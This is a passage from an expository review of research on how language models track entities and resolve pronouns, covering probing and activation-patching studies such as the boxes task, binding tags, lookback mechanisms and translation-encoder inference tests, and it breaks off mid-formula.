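A discourse model must record which entities exist and what happens to them. If a chest contains only a key and somebody takes the key, a reader can infer that the chest is now empty without being told. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for this kind of information in BART and T5, two encoder-decoder language models.

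One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The researchers first trained the models to predict the next instruction, then froze them and trained a linear probe to recover what each beaker contained. The probe used the vectors for the words that described the beaker at the start of the text. These vectors can reflect later instructions because the encoder processes text in both directions.

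Let $\bar h_b$ be the average hidden state of the words describing beaker $b$, and let $\bar e_\phi$ be the average hidden state that the same encoder computes for a statement $\phi$, such as "the first beaker has 2 red". The probe chooses the statement

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_{\phi}\; (W \bar h_b) \cdot \bar e_\phi$$

and training adjusts only the matrix $W$. The other dataset, TextWorld, comes from text adventure games with doors, keys and containers. There the probe labels each statement as true, false or unknown.

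| Source of the prediction | Alchemy, entities fully correct (%) | TextWorld, entities fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

The probe often got part of the state wrong. With T5, it recovered the contents of all seven beakers in 14.3% of cases and the complete state of the TextWorld game in 53.8%.

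Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, examined which Alchemy beakers the probe got right. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents. The opening description states those contents, and the probe was reading the words of that description. Another 24.9% had started with liquid and ended up empty. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that the beaker is empty, whatever it held before.

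These two groups make up 87.6% of cases, and the probe was right on 86.8% of them. On the remaining 12.4%, where it had to combine the starting contents with later changes, it was right 3.1% of the time. Almost all of the overall score therefore comes from the easy cases. Kim and Schuster say the other experiments in the study have similar problems.

Li and colleagues also ran an intervention, whose results are harder to attribute to a correlation in the data. They took two texts that began with the same description. In the first text, the first beaker was then emptied, and in the second text, the second beaker was. They copied the hidden states describing the second beaker from the second text into the first and had the model generate the next instruction. If the model now treated both beakers as empty, it shouldn't generate an instruction to pour from either. With T5, 75.4% of the instructions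 were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

So the model uses information about the beakers' state when it writes. But every change in this experiment emptied a beaker, which is one of the easy cases. The model could have succeeded by marking a beaker as "drained", without working out how much liquid was left.

A 3.1% score on hard cases doesn't prove that T5 can't track entities, either, because Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of what happens when colours mix.

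### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a task without these complications. A text describes the contents of seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then lists up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. For example:

- Box 1 contains the key. Box 2 contains the lamp and the rope.
- Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2.
- Remove the lamp from Box 2.
- Box 2 contains ...

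The answer is the rope and the key, and a model has to name both and nothing else. No single operation resets a box, and everyday objects are assigned to the boxes at random, so knowing where ropes are usually kept doesn't help. The researchers reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box. They compared it with a baseline that randomly chooses up to three of the objects mentioned with that box.

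GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the original contents. GPT-3.5 did much better, consistently beating the baseline and still answering correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven operations. It lost only a little accuracy when the two worked examples in its prompt used different objects and wording from the test, so it wasn't just filling slots in a familiar sentence. But when the operations included "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", which doesn't name the objects, its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as changes accumulated.

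Small models could learn the task with direct training. T5-base, the size that had done best in the Alchemy study, became nearly perfect after training on boxes examples. When trained only on examples with at most two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer sequences. A network of the same design that had not been trained on ordinary text learned mainly to answer that boxes were empty. Training on ordinary text had therefore taught T5 something useful for tracking objects, but T5 needed further training to use it on this task.

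### Does training on code help?

GPT-3.5 was trained on a great deal of computer code as well as text, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this was why it tracked entities better than GPT-3. Predicting code may train a model to track changes, because a programmer who writes `x = 3` and later `x = x + 1` has to know the current value of `x`. One GPT-3.5 model that was trained on code but not on human feedback also beat all the GPT-3 models.

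*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this idea on open models by comparing each base model with a version that its developers had trained further on code. The additional training clearly helped the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It helped the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8-billion-parameter Gemma models only slightly. DeepSeek may have gained more despite its size because it received 2 trillion additional tokens, four times as many as the Llama models. The best model overall, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained on instructions, was right on 64.9% of the boxes that at least one operation had affected.

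Further training on mathematics improved performance little or not at all. For one such model, based on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy on changed boxes rose from 4.3% to 5.9%, while accuracy on boxes that no operation had affected fell from 97.9% to 89.3%. But there was often much less mathematics data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of data.

The code comparisons have a related weakness because the code models were trained on hundreds of billions more tokens than their base models, and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text. Code is still the most likely explanation for gains this large, but Kim and colleagues didn't rule out that more training of any kind would have helped.

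### Stories instead of boxes

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) argued that the boxes task is more like running a program than reading. Nobody had compared models with people on that task. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote templates for short stories about somebody tidying a room. In one story, Anna puts a postcard in a box, notices a scarf in a basket, moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The question is where one of the objects ended up.

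The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one container to four objects in four containers. In the explicit task, people and models had to name the final location. In the implicit task, people chose between two options, and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two continuations. For example, after a wallet has moved from a bag to a box, the model should give a higher probability to a sentence in which Emma takes it from the box than to one in which she takes it from the bag.

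The study recruited 48 native English speakers and tested them on the first four levels. It excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, leaving 41 people for the explicit task and 43 for the implicit one.

| Task | Level 1 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Human average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 87.2 | 65.0 | 75.3 |
| Implicit | 89.0 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

Each additional level reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 32%. Longer stories also put more text between an object and the question, so the researchers varied which object they asked about. The object's position had no clear effect, which suggests that the difficulty came from the number of things to keep track of.

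On the implicit task, accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Pythia reached human level at 410 million parameters. OLMo 2, another open family, started higher, at 88.5% with 1 billion parameters. The smaller models became less accurate as the stories became more complex, as people did. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, stayed close to 100% at every level of complexity.

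To check whether models were relying on typical pairings, such as keys and drawers, the researchers replaced the objects with invented words like "gallel" or unlikely ones like a volcano or justice. The models gave these stories far lower probabilities than the originals, at least $10^{17}$ times lower for the versions with invented words. Yet accuracy stayed within three percentage points in every model family, so familiar pairings can't explain the results.

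### What the stories leave out

The claim that models exceed people needs qualifying. Readers had 40 seconds for the story and then 15 seconds to read and answer the question, whereas a transformer can attend to every word of the story while it answers. The human scores therefore measure memory as well as comprehension. Kim and Schuster had already argued that a fair comparison on such tasks would let people reread the text, and people had no trouble with the boxes task when they could reread. On the other hand, the models were tested on a harder mix of stories. Of their 550 trials per task, 350 came from levels 4 and 5, the two most complex, while a third of the human trials came from level 4 and none from level 5.

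The templates also make the task simpler than it looks. In every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence that names the object also names its final container. A model can answer by finding that sentence and copying the container's name. It has to ignore containers that the object has left and containers that hold other objects, but it never has to combine two changes. The invented words don't test for this strategy because they leave the sentence structure unchanged.

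Some of the implicit items are easier still. In three of the 11 printed examples, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container that the story never mentions. A model could get these right just by preferring words that have already appeared. This shortcut can't explain scores near 100%, but it might help explain the score of a small model whose average is close to the human one.

The stories also test only locations, not whether a container is now empty or who knows where the watch is. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their results don't establish human-level comprehension of longer texts. They also note that Pythia and OLMo 2 were trained on some code, so the study can't show whether training on text alone would have been enough.

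### Why the format changes the verdict

The boxes task requires a model to list what a container holds, while the stories require it to locate an object. To list the contents of Box 2, a model must start with what was there and apply every later operation that affected it, and one missing object makes the whole answer wrong. To locate the watch, it needs only the watch's latest move, and on the implicit task it has an even chance of guessing right. A model can therefore fail on the boxes and still succeed on the stories.

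A model's score also depends on how it gives its answer. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions scored 78.0% when the researchers compared probabilities (the implicit test) and 55.3% when it had to name the location (the explicit test). The 13-billion version named the right location 65.6% of the time, well below the human average of 75.3%, and only the 32-billion version (93.5%) clearly scored higher than people. Training on instructions raised explicit scores by as much as 52 points but didn't improve implicit ones, and it lowered the 1-billion model's implicit score from 88.5% to 78.0%. It seems to have taught the models to answer questions about locations, not to track objects better.

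A model can succeed on the boxes task without keeping a running record of the boxes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models gather the contents of the relevant box only when they reach the question, and that they often fail on new variants of the task.

### What has changed since 2020

The story results refute the strongest version of the view that models encode grammar but not reference. A watch and a letter are both singular and both "it", as are a drawer and a basket, so a model can't use agreement to choose between containers. Always choosing the container mentioned last would also fail on many stories. Models that answer almost perfectly must therefore connect each object with its own place. The results also undermine the 2023 idea that only very large models or models trained heavily on code have this ability,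 at least when the text states the latest location directly.

Drożdż and Heilbron's stories add little to the 2020 findings about pronouns. They nearly always repeat an object's name instead of using a pronoun, and when they do use "it", only one object is a plausible antecedent, so they provide no new evidence about a "she" that could be Maria or Elena. Drożdż and Heilbron also measured only the models' answers and probabilities, so their results don't show that a model keeps a stable representation of each entity as a text goes on. Sorodoc and colleagues had looked for such representations and not found them. In 2024, Llama 3 also still had difficulty counting entities when a text about John's dog and Mark's dog didn't state that they were different animals.

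## By what steps do current models retrieve the right entity?

Language models mostly look up the right entity when they need it. As a model reads, it attaches tags that mark which people and things belong together. To answer a question, it uses the matching tag to find the right word in the text, then copies it. Researchers have inferred this since 2023 by changing hidden states and checking how the answer changes, mostly in open models and on short artificial texts.

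Researchers may be able to predict with a probe, from the hidden state just before the answer, that a model is about to output "apple". But the probe doesn't establish whether that state contains the answer itself or only information about where "apple" appears in the text. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with activation patching, by copying the state into a run on a different text. The model would then output "apple" if the state contained the answer, or whatever word is in the same place in the new text if the state contained only the location.

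### Tags that tie things together

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in, a model must link Bob to Thailand rather than France. Researchers call this binding.

Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag to each vector. If $e$ is a person, $a$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair in order of appearance, then

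$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms identify the person or country and the $b$ terms are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's.

Using the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second country tags by averaging over 500 texts to cancel out the particular countries. They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. They did the same for the people.

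| Change to the hidden states | Correct about first person (%) | Correct about second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors to the countries | 98 | 100 |

A confused model would have been right about half the time. The scores were near zero, so the model was consistently giving the other person's city, as the hypothesis predicts. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs.

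The tag is not simply the word's position in the text. Transformers receive separate information about position, and when Feng and Steinhardt altered it so that the two names traded places, the answers hardly changed. The tags also worked outside the task they came from, though less well. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from a task with short biographies. The effect was clearer in larger models, but models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task, so they don't always bind things this way.

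### Following the tag to the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama-7B reads these tags, using seven boxes whose contents never changed. The prompt contained "The apple is in Box F" and six similar statements, and ended with "Box F contains the". Because the object came before the box in the original statement, the model couldn't answer correctly by continuing a phrase it had already seen.

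They found 72 attention heads that do the work. With every other head's output replaced by its average, the model was still right 66% of the time, the same as the complete model. Guessing among the seven objects gives 14%. The heads form a chain:

1. At the first "F", heads attend to the rest of that statement. (Their role is the least certain, because it rests on attention patterns alone.)
2. At the "F" in the question, heads attend back to the first "F" and pick up the object's place in the list.
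3. At the final "the", heads receive this place from the "F" in the question.
4. Other heads at "the" use the place to attend to "apple" and copy it into the answer.

To check that the middle steps pass on an object's position in the list rather than its name, the researchers used a text that listed a document, a pot and a cross, with a question about the box that held the document. They replaced the output of the middle attention heads with their output from another text, where the answer was "computer", the third object listed. The model answered "cross", the third object in the original text.

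Two versions of Llama-7B further trained on arithmetic scored 82% on this task. The same heads accounted for most of the accuracy in both. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the final, word-copying heads from either version into the original model, its accuracy rose to match. Training on arithmetic had improved the existing look-up. Kim and colleagues found that training on mathematics gave almost no such benefit when the contents of the boxes changed, which suggests that a better look-up doesn't by itself help a model follow changes.

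A later study distinguishes more cleanly between the directions and the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, which is the correct answer. In a second story, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, and the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers took the hidden state just before the answer in the second story and copied it into the first.

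When the researchers copied the state from any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the state evidently encoded something like "the first drink", and the first drink in the new story was beer. When they copied the state from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so it had used that description to retrieve the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

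Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model makes two copies of a tag. One, the address, sits beside information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes where the question arises, and attention matches the pointer to the address. Answering a question about a character takes two lookbacks, one from the character and container to the drink's tag and one from that tag to the drink itself. The researchers suggest that models learn this because they process text without access to what comes next. Storing labelled information is easier than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

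The stories also tested whether the model tracked what each character knows. If the text said that one character could see the other's actions, a further lookback brought in information about the observed character, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. With only two characters, the experiment couldn't establish exactly what that information was. Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

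### Why one kind of tag is not enough

If models relied only on order of appearance, long lists should cause no special trouble as long as each pair had a distinct tag. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that the tags blur. They used lists of up to 20 pairs and designed texts in which different kinds of directions would lead to different answers. A short version goes like this:

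- First text: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Researchers copied the hidden state of the second text's last word into the first text, at a layer before the model had retrieved the answer.

| If the copied state contains | The model should answer |
|---|---|
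| The place of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

With 20 pairs, the model's answer depended almost entirely on a pair's place in the list when the pair was near the beginning or end. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others were words from neighbouring pairs. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier result with two pairs, where making the two tags very similar reduced the model's accuracy to about 50%, as if it could no longer tell them apart.

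In the middle of a list, the model relies more on the name in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer, depending on word order. If the list includes "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include "Tim", which came first. The model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for the word that goes with Tim. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", whose vector can't include "tea" because "tea" comes later, so an earlier step has to prepare a pointer to "Tim".

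This test can't distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the word "pie" itself, so the researchers ran another one. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which appears nowhere in the first. If the copied state had contained the word, the model should have output "cod". It didn't, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The state at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which failed because "cod" wasn't in the first text.

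Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three sources in a formula for the score of the $i$-th candidate:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ varies along the list. Each of the other two terms adds weight to only one candidate, the one that goes with the name ($i_L$) or the one the pointer refers to ($i_R$), and the amount depends on that candidate's place in the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for how closely they matched the probabilities of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every candidate the same probability.

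That comparison makes position look less useful than it is, because the 0.44 is for a version that puts all its probability on one candidate. A version that used only the bell curve scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. Position still contributes much to retrieval, but it isn't precise enough to pick out one pair among many.

The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs, information about place nearly disappeared in the first half of the text, except for the first pair, and the search by name also weakened. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

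### No running record of the boxes

In all these texts, the facts given at the start stay true. In Kim and Schuster's boxes task, the contents of the boxes change, and a model could track them by updating a record of each box as it reads. Tang and colleagues looked for such a record, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last word before the answer, which is "the" in "Box 1 contains the".

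| What the probe predicts about an object | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven boxes it is in, if any | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether it is in the box in question | nearly 0.9 | about 0.5 |

The model had information about the box in question, but little about where the other objects were. Another set of probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the model had kept some information about the other objects but had not organised it by box.

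The 0.9 accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most mentioned objects are in one of the other six boxes, so a probe that always output "no" would usually be right. Tang and colleagues report more informative figures in an appendix: the probe found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects it placed there were correct. They also tried to read each box's current contents earlier, at the operations that changed it. Accuracy was almost as high, at 88%, but those probes found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they placed in a box were there. This contrast is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the model puts the answer together after the question arrives. The evidence would be stronger if they had run the earlier probes on more than the last layer.

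A model could also work through the operations only after the question appears, one by one in successive layers. In that case the box's earlier contents should become readable in lower layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues found that both became readable in about the same layers, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant operations together.

Without worked examples in its prompt, CodeLlama gave a complete correct answer for at most 28.5% of the non-empty boxes that an operation had changed. A model that usually fails might well lack a running record. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern in its hidden states, but it was also tested without worked examples, and it was right 29% of the time after one change to the box. With two examples it was right 91% of the time, but nobody has probed it with those examples in the prompt.

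### One example, step by step

A model like CodeLlama might be given this text to complete: "The key is in Box 1, the lamp and the rope are in Box 2, the cup is in Box 3. Put the watch into Box 2. Remove the lamp from Box 2. Box 2 contains the". On the evidence so far, it processes the text roughly as follows.

1. At the first "Box 2", the hidden state takes in the lamp and the rope, with their places in the order of mention.
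2. At "Put the watch into Box 2", the hidden state takes in the watch in the same way. The model doesn't merge it with the lamp and the rope.
3. At "Remove the lamp", the vector for this second "lamp" acquires a tag meaning "removed". The vectors in the first sentence stay as they were, since a left-to-right model can't go back and change them.
4. At the "Box 2" in the question, attention heads collect the places of the objects that the text has put in Box 2.
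5. At the final "the", other heads attend to those objects and raise their probabilities. The removal tag keeps the lamp's probability from rising as much, so the model says "rope" or "watch".

Tang and colleagues found four groups of heads for adding objects, with the same roles as those in the 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues. Many of the individual heads were different, but they passed on the objects' places in much the same form. Keeping the original and added objects separate makes it harder for the model to list them together. After a single "Put", CodeLlama listed the complete contents only 19% of the time, and usually named either the original objects or the new one.

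Removal works differently. Tang and colleagues compared each object's rank among the model's possible next words with and without a "Remove" sentence. The sentence lowered the removed object's rank relative to the others, even when the object was removed from a different box than the one being asked about. The tag seems to indicate that an object is gone, but not which box it was removed from.

An intervention supported this. A probe could read the removal at both the object ("lamp") and the box number ("2"). When the information was erased at the number, the model still left the lamp out. When it was erased at "lamp", in the early layers, the model named the lamp again. So the model used the copy at "lamp", even though the probe read the one at the number more accurately. How the tag affects the final word is still unclear, because attempts to trace its path failed.

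In the original task, each kind of object appears only once, so a general tag gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues identified three situations in which the tag should give the wrong answer and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag corrected this error.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B errors (%) | Llama-3.1-70B errors (%) | Errors corrected, 13B / 70B (%) |
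|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes it from Box 0 | 84 | 49 | 66 / 59 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56 | 27 | 73 / 74 |
| The text removes the peach, then puts it in another box | 62 | 1 | 24 / 50 |

Predicting new errors from a model's internal workings and then finding them is much stronger evidence than explaining known errors. The two pills are the clearest case. The hat is a less fair test, since the instruction makes no sense and some readers might also conclude that the hat is gone. The peach shows a limit of the account, because Llama's answers almost always reflected the peach's return. In the larger model, then, something must override the tag when a later sentence reintroduces the object.

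### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion for swaps, which Tang and colleagues didn't study. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model reads an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, then a question about what Box R contains. It could update its record of both boxes as soon as it reads the instruction. Or it could keep the original pairs and redirect the look-up when it reads the question, so that it searches for S's tag instead of R's and finds the sock.

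They patched the full stop after the swap and, separately, the colon just before the answer. If the model had written a complete new record at the full stop, patching there should have affected answers about every box. It mainly affected answers about the box in the original question, while patching the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect across all three. Information about the sock also went directly from the word "sock" to the answer rather than through Box R. Both results favour the explanation that the model redirects the look-up.

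In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy. The complete model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. One group of heads does the redirecting. When Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a text whose answer was in the first pair, the score for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, the score for the other text's answer rose by 0.26, so the heads passed on a location rather than a word, as in the drinks story.

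Oh and Demberg then tested whether these heads compare tags. Attention depends on how well a query vector at the current word matches a key vector at an earlier one. Changing either the tag in the query or the tags in the keys moved attention to the other pair. Changing both almost cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads compare tags. This pattern was clear only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The effects were much weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and in two Llama models changing both did not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg interpret this as one strategy with different implementations. The four models provide fairly consistent evidence for redirecting at the question, but not for how they do it.

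### Choosing between "her" and "them"

Pronouns pose a different problem, because the model has to determine which entities a pronoun refers to before choosing it. Dang and colleagues studied this with pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and the same sentence with "bike" in place of "sister".

"Them" is a natural continuation of the first sentence but an odd one of the second, since people don't wave at bikes. The researchers generated 300 sentences of each type and kept those of the first type where the model preferred the plural. They then ran the model on the "sister" sentence, replaced parts of the computation with the corresponding parts from the "bike" sentence, and measured how far the probability of "them" fell.

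In Qwen3-1.7B, this identified three groups of heads. The first is a single head in layer 13, the one that links pronouns to earlier names. The second group finds the phrase that could serve as a plural antecedent. Its strongest head, in layer 17, attends from the last word to all of "Mary and her sister" but only as far as "her" in "Mary and her bike". The third group, two heads in layer 23, selects the antecedent. These heads attend to both Mary and the sister when "them" is likely, and mainly to Mary when it isn't. Their attention to the second noun relative to the first had a correlation of almost 0.8 with the model's preference for the plural.

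Dang and colleagues also varied the sentences to see whether the model had the same preferences as people. Earlier experiments had found that readers more readily group two things as "they" when they are of a similar kind, and when "and" joins them instead of "with". The table gives the probability of a plural pronoun minus that of a singular one, calculated from the study's regression for people of different genders.

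| People or things seen | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, David | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Mary, her brother | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Mary, her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

Each effect goes in the same direction as in the human findings. The study didn't give people the same sentences, so we can't tell whether the effects are the same size. The bike result is also partly due to the verbs, which the researchers chose because they don't suit objects. The difference between "and" and "with" doesn't have this problem, since John can wave at Mary and David either way.

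Patching shows that these heads matter for choosing "them". The role of each group is mostly inferred from where it attends, and the models were small, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model picks out the right person, which matters most for reference. After "Mary and her sister", a singular "her" could mean either woman, and the study counts both as the same answer.

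### Is looking things up a way of representing them?

It is debatable whether a model that works like this represents entities at all. A discourse model, in the linguists' sense, has a separate representation for each entity, and there is a good case that these models don't meet that standard. Tang and colleagues found no record of what each box currently holds, only separate traces of the sentences that mentioned it. The removal tag strengthens the case, because a representation of an entity has to distinguish two things even if they have the same name. In more than half the texts where the pill in Box 0 was removed, CodeLlama lost the pill in Box 3 because it had marked the word "pill" rather than one of the pills.

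The case for saying yes is that a record doesn't have to be kept up to date. A bank that stored only deposits and withdrawals, and added them up whenever a customer asked for the balance, would still be keeping track of the account. Binding tags do a similar job for a model. They mark which things belong together whatever the things are, they work across different tasks, and swapping Alice's and Bob's tags swaps the model's answers about them. A model that merely associated words with one another would have no such tags.

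The bank comparison holds only when the sum is right. For facts that don't change, it usually is, and it seems fair to say that these models represent which mentions go together. Whether they also represent an entity's current state depends on the model. CodeLlama's method works mainly when the text happens to suit it. Llama-3.1-70B handles the returning peach almost perfectly but still loses the second pill in 27% of cases. Models that reason in writing may do better, because they can write down what each box contains after every step and read it back. This running record would be in the text rather than in the hidden states, and none of these studies tested it.

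Most of these look-ups also begin with a label that the text repeats, such as "Box F" or "Tim". When "She" could mean Maria or Elena, the text provides no such label. A model could use tags to find what Maria brought once it had linked "She" to Maria, but these experiments don't show how it would choose Maria over Elena.

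## What do translation encoders represent about pronoun reference?

In the main early test of pronoun reference in translation encoders, all four encoders scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, ran the test on recurrent encoders like those that had done well on word forms and sentence structure. The result is limited evidence that these encoders represent grammar but not reference, because the sentences also required knowledge of the world, and even a network trained specifically for the task scored at chance. A probe of a different translation encoder did find some information about coreference in easier cases.

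### Pronouns as an inference task

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the context, supports, or entails, another, the hypothesis. For example, "The kid is sliding down a tan plastic slide" entails "The kid is sliding." Poliak and colleagues chose this task because it let them test several kinds of meaning with the same type of classifier and the same score.

They took their sentence pairs from White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017), who describe in *Inference is Everything* how they converted existing annotations into inference problems, which they call recasting. The pronoun problems came from a collection of 943 pairs of sentences that, according to *Mind the GAP*, undergraduates had written. The two sentences in each pair start the same way but end differently, so that the pronoun changes its referent:

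- The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen.
- The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen.

White and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn. The first sentence entails "The bee landed on the flower because the bee wanted pollen" but not "because the flower wanted pollen". Each pair of twin sentences therefore gives four inference problems, two where the entailment holds and two where it doesn't.

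Poliak and colleagues give the example "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child", with the hypothesis "Sara adopted Jill, Jill wanted a child". The right answer is "not entailed", because Sara wanted the child. Sara and Jill are both female, so gender agreement doesn't show which of them "she" refers to. If the sentence ended with "she needed a home" instead, "she" would refer to Jill, and the hypothesis "Sara adopted Jill, Jill needed a home" would be entailed.

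The study also used two other sets of recast problems. One was about semantic proto-roles, which are properties a participant has in an event, such as being aware of it or choosing to take part. The linguist David Dowty proposed in 1991 that roles like "agent" are bundles of such properties. Annotators had read sentences like "The antibody killed the virus" and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing. White and colleagues turned this question into the hypothesis "The antibody caused the killing to happen" and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as entailment.

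The other set was about paraphrase. "So our work must continue" entails "So our labor must continue", but "Friday had beautiful weather" doesn't entail "Friday had beautiful forecast".

Bad labels can't explain the failure on pronouns. When White and colleagues checked 100 problems from each set, 98% of the pronoun labels were correct, compared with 94% for proto-roles and 85% for paraphrases.

### The encoders and their scores

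Poliak and colleagues trained four systems to translate English into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German. The first three each learned from 2 million sentences of United Nations text, and the German system learned from a different corpus. Each encoder was a four-layer LSTM that read the sentence in both directions, and the decoder used attention.

They then froze the encoders and ran the context and the hypothesis through them separately. They represented each sentence as a vector of 1,000 numbers by concatenating the top layer's last states from the left-to-right and right-to-left readings. The classifier was a linear probe that took the two concatenated sentence vectors as input.

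| | Pronouns (%) | Proto-roles (%) | Paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest label | 50.0 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| English–Arabic encoder | 49.8 | 72.1 | 56.2 |
| English–Spanish encoder | 50.0 | 74.2 | 56.1 |
| English–Chinese encoder | 50.0 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| English–German encoder | 50.0 | 73.1 | 55.5 |
| Network trained for inference | 49.5 | 80.6 | 80.5 |

The classifiers clearly beat the baseline on proto-roles, fell slightly below it on paraphrases and matched it on pronouns. Poliak and colleagues conclude that the encoders "might learn the most about semantic proto-roles" and "do not focus on anaphora resolution". The second conclusion is a weaker claim than that the encoders do not learn reference.

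The pronoun scores are suspiciously close to 50%, since independent guesses on about 1,000 test problems would usually miss 50% by a point or two. A classifier gets almost exactly 50% if it gives every problem the same answer, or if it gives the same answer to both hypotheses for each context. The second is quite plausible because the hypotheses differ in one noun, so their vectors are probably very similar. In either case, the classifier seems to have found nothing useful in the vectors.

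### Could this classifier have succeeded?

A linear classifier can't compare two vectors that it receives end to end. Suppose an encoder had resolved every pronoun correctly. Let $r$ be 1 if the pronoun refers to the first person named and −1 if it refers to the second. Let $q$ be 1 if the hypothesis puts the first person's name in place of the pronoun and −1 if it uses the second person's. The hypothesis is correct whenever $r$ and $q$ are equal. From these two numbers, the classifier can compute only a score of the form

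$$s = \alpha r + \beta q + \gamma$$

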